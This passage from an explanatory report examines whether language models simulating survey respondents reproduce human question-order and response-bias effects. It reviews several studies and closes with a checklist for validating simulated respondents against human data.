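The details in a persona prompt also have an order. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 Americans in 100 random orders and asked for each person's views on 30 policy issues. On 13 of the issues, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were 10 to 20 percentage points apart. Estimated support for one abortion policy, concerning rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, ranged from 21% to 41%.

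Shor and colleagues regard this as a severe problem, but the gap between the extremes of 100 runs overstates the usual variation. The standard deviation across runs was only 1 to 4 points, and for 26 of the 30 issues it was no larger than chance could produce with 200 independent answers. Their table has no comparison with repeated runs in a fixed order, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the reordering. The experiment also used only one old model and did not change the order of the survey questions.

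### The target depends on the use

The Clinton–Gore poll gives a different target for each use of a simulation:

| Use | What the simulation should produce |
|---|---|
| Estimating opinion of each man on his own | Clinton 50%, Gore 68% |
| Predicting a poll with Clinton first | Clinton 50%, Gore 60% |
| Predicting a poll that randomises the order | Clinton 53.5%, Gore 64% |
| Predicting the order experiment | Clinton +7 points, Gore −8 points |
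| Choosing questions | A warning that this pair is more sensitive to order than most |

A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A model that put Clinton at 50% and Gore at 60% in either order would predict the Clinton-first poll perfectly but miss the order effect. If a model instead overestimated both men's ratings by 10 points in both orders, its estimates of opinion would be poor, but its order shifts would be exactly right because the error cancels when we subtract one order's result from the other's.

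When researchers use a model to estimate public opinion, its failure to reproduce an order effect is usually a minor problem compared with its other errors. In the draft by Shor and colleagues, the models' estimates of public support were wrong by an average of 8 to 24 points, depending on the model. Question order shifted people's answers about union and business contributions by 4 to 6 points where the effect was significant, and most survey questions show no order effect.

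A simulator that reproduces each question's average but not its order effects would not help someone testing a questionnaire decide whether two questions can safely go next to each other.

### Does a match mean that the model answers like a person?

A model can reproduce one human order effect without answering as people do in general. On the Clinton–Gore pair, a model that repeats its first answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers afresh would show shifts of about +7 and −7 points, close to the +5 and −9 among people who said yes or no. But after a question about Bob Dole, it would call Newt Gingrich honest 54% of the time, while only 41% of people did.

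Research on other survey effects also suggests that a single match is weak evidence. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on 2,578 pairs of questions. The tests covered wording and answer formats, not question order.

In some pairs of questions, the second version contained a change that shifts people's answers, such as a leading "Wouldn't you agree" or an added "don't know" option. In others, it contained only typing errors or scrambled letters, which generally don't affect people's answers. No model moved in the human direction on all five types of meaningful change, and the spelling errors significantly affected every model. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still shifted its answers for three of the five types.

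Chat versions of Llama 2, trained on human feedback, tended to react less than the base versions to question changes that affect people's answers, especially changes in wording, but more to spelling errors. A result from a base model may therefore not apply to the chat model built from it.

Tjuatja and colleagues also found that how well a model reproduced the distribution of human opinions did not indicate how well it reproduced human reactions to a change in the questionnaire. This is their most relevant finding for simulated surveys, because companies and researchers usually validate a simulator by comparing its percentages with those of a real poll. A close match is little evidence of how the simulator will respond to a new question order.

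Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected direction of each effect from earlier research and did not put their own questions to people. They could therefore check only whether the models' answers shifted in the expected direction, not whether they shifted by the right amount.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports similar tests on nine newer models, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Across 167,400 simulated interviews, the tests varied the wording and the answer options but not the order of the questions. Every model chose an option more often when it was last in the list than when it was first, with increases ranging from 5% to about 2,000%.

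The models' preference for the last option resembles the recency effect in Gallup's telephone polls. But the models received written text, and people who read a list tend to favour the options at the top, so the same result matches a telephone survey but not a web survey. The resemblance does not show that models favour the last option for the same reason as people on the telephone, who may remember it best.

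The larger models were more stable. In many cases, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change for more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so for fewer than 5% on average. But a model that gives the same answer in all 25 repetitions of both versions of a question also counts as fully stable. Such stability may come from saturation, and it would be a fault in a model that is supposed to react to an earlier question.

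### Finding a match by trying many set-ups

Researchers who simulate a survey choose a model, a prompt, a temperature, and how to describe respondents and present the questions. This freedom, called analytic flexibility, can matter a lot, as Cummins's 252 versions of one simulation show. In earlier experiments, order effects also changed greatly with the persona, the temperature and the answer letters.

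Trying many set-ups makes a spurious match easy to find. If a model's order shifts were random, and each set-up had a one-in-four chance of getting both directions right for a pair, the chance that at least one of ten independent set-ups would do so is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. This can mislead even an honest researcher, since someone who knows the published result may reasonably take a match as a sign that the prompt is finally working.

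One remedy is to choose the set-up using some question pairs and test it on others. A stronger one is to publish the predictions before the human answers exist.

### The case for limited use

A simulation may help researchers decide what to test on people even if it cannot replace them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) on survey experiments. Simulated respondents predicted the direction and relative size of the effects but systematically overestimated how large the effects were.

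A split-ballot test of question order is a survey experiment, so the finding may extend to question order. If it does, a simulation could help a researcher decide which of 20 question pairs most needs a test on people, though it would exaggerate the size of the effects. Kang's results are a reason for doubt, because the small Qwen model often got the direction of the effect wrong too, and the size of its shifts depended on the letters used to label the answers.

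Bafna and colleagues tested a different use, ranking questions before a survey begins. They built a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 people who had taken a Baltimore survey in 2025, using the person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions in July 2026, before any of the 1,161 people in the new sample had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results.

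The measure of success was Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how well the rankings from two random halves of the human sample agreed.

| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
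| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low answers. Its rho was 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. The 0.71 is uncertain because it is based on just 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. Individual estimates could also be far off. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had.

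The ranking by variance did not reach statistical significance. This is a serious weakness for predicting order effects, because answers have more room to shift on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Further training on answers from an earlier year of the survey raised the figure to about 0.44, still less than half of what the human data would allow.

Bafna and colleagues' design would also work well for studying question order, which they did not test. Researchers could register the simulated order shifts for 20 or 30 new question pairs and then run the split-ballot experiment on people. No published study appears to have done this.

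### Pew's assessment

Pollsters have been more sceptical. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026) conclude that synthetic surveys do a poor job of estimating the public mood. They tested digital twins, which are simulated counterparts of particular people. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (chapter "How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion").

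Shor and colleagues found a similar imbalance between the parties. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was about 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans.

These faults could distort an order effect even if a model responded to the earlier question exactly as people do. Suppose 10% of a group repeat their first answer, and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. If 60% of the group would let businesses contribute to campaigns and 40% would let unions do so, each share shifts by 2 points when its question comes second (10% of the 20-point gap). If a simulation exaggerates the group's partisanship, making the shares 90% and 10%, the same rate of repetition shifts each share by 8 points.

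Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, said in Pew's May 2026 *Q&A* on threats to polling that the organisation interviews only real people. Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate their answers more accurately, but also objects on principle, because polls exist to give the public a voice. That objection would still apply to replacing a poll with a model that reproduced order effects more accurately, but it applies much less to using a simulation to improve a questionnaire that people will then answer.

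### A practical check

A researcher who plans to use simulated respondents where question order could matter can test them first:

1. Write down the model, the prompt, the temperature, the personas and the size of difference that would still count as a match. Do this before comparing any results with human data, and report every set-up that was tried, including those that failed.

2. Run both orders with the same mix of personas, giving the questions in successive turns. Also ask each question alone. A question should get the same answers alone as it does in first position, apart from sampling noise. If it doesn't, something other than the earlier question differs between the versions.

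3. Include pairs with well-established human results, such as the abortion questions. The relationship and life-satisfaction pair is a poor choice for showing a large effect, because the original finding failed to replicate. Add pairs that show no order effect in people, to catch a model that reacts to any earlier question.

4. Include new pairs with no published result. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) warns that the evidence for digital twins comes from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, which may be in the models' training data. A model that reproduces only the famous order effects may be recalling them.

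5. Swap the answer letters and report the results for each version separately.

6. Report the spread of answers to each question, both within and between personas, since uniform answers can hide an order effect. In the Singapore simulation, eight of the 27 questions had no spread at all with either method. Every simulated person gave theft the lowest possible rating, for example, while real Singaporeans varied.

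7. Compare the shifts and the full table of paired answers with those of real people, collecting new human data for the new pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point shift on a question that divides people about equally, a split-ballot experiment needs about 800 people in each half. Extra model runs cannot make up for a smaller human sample, because they reduce only the model's share of the sampling error.
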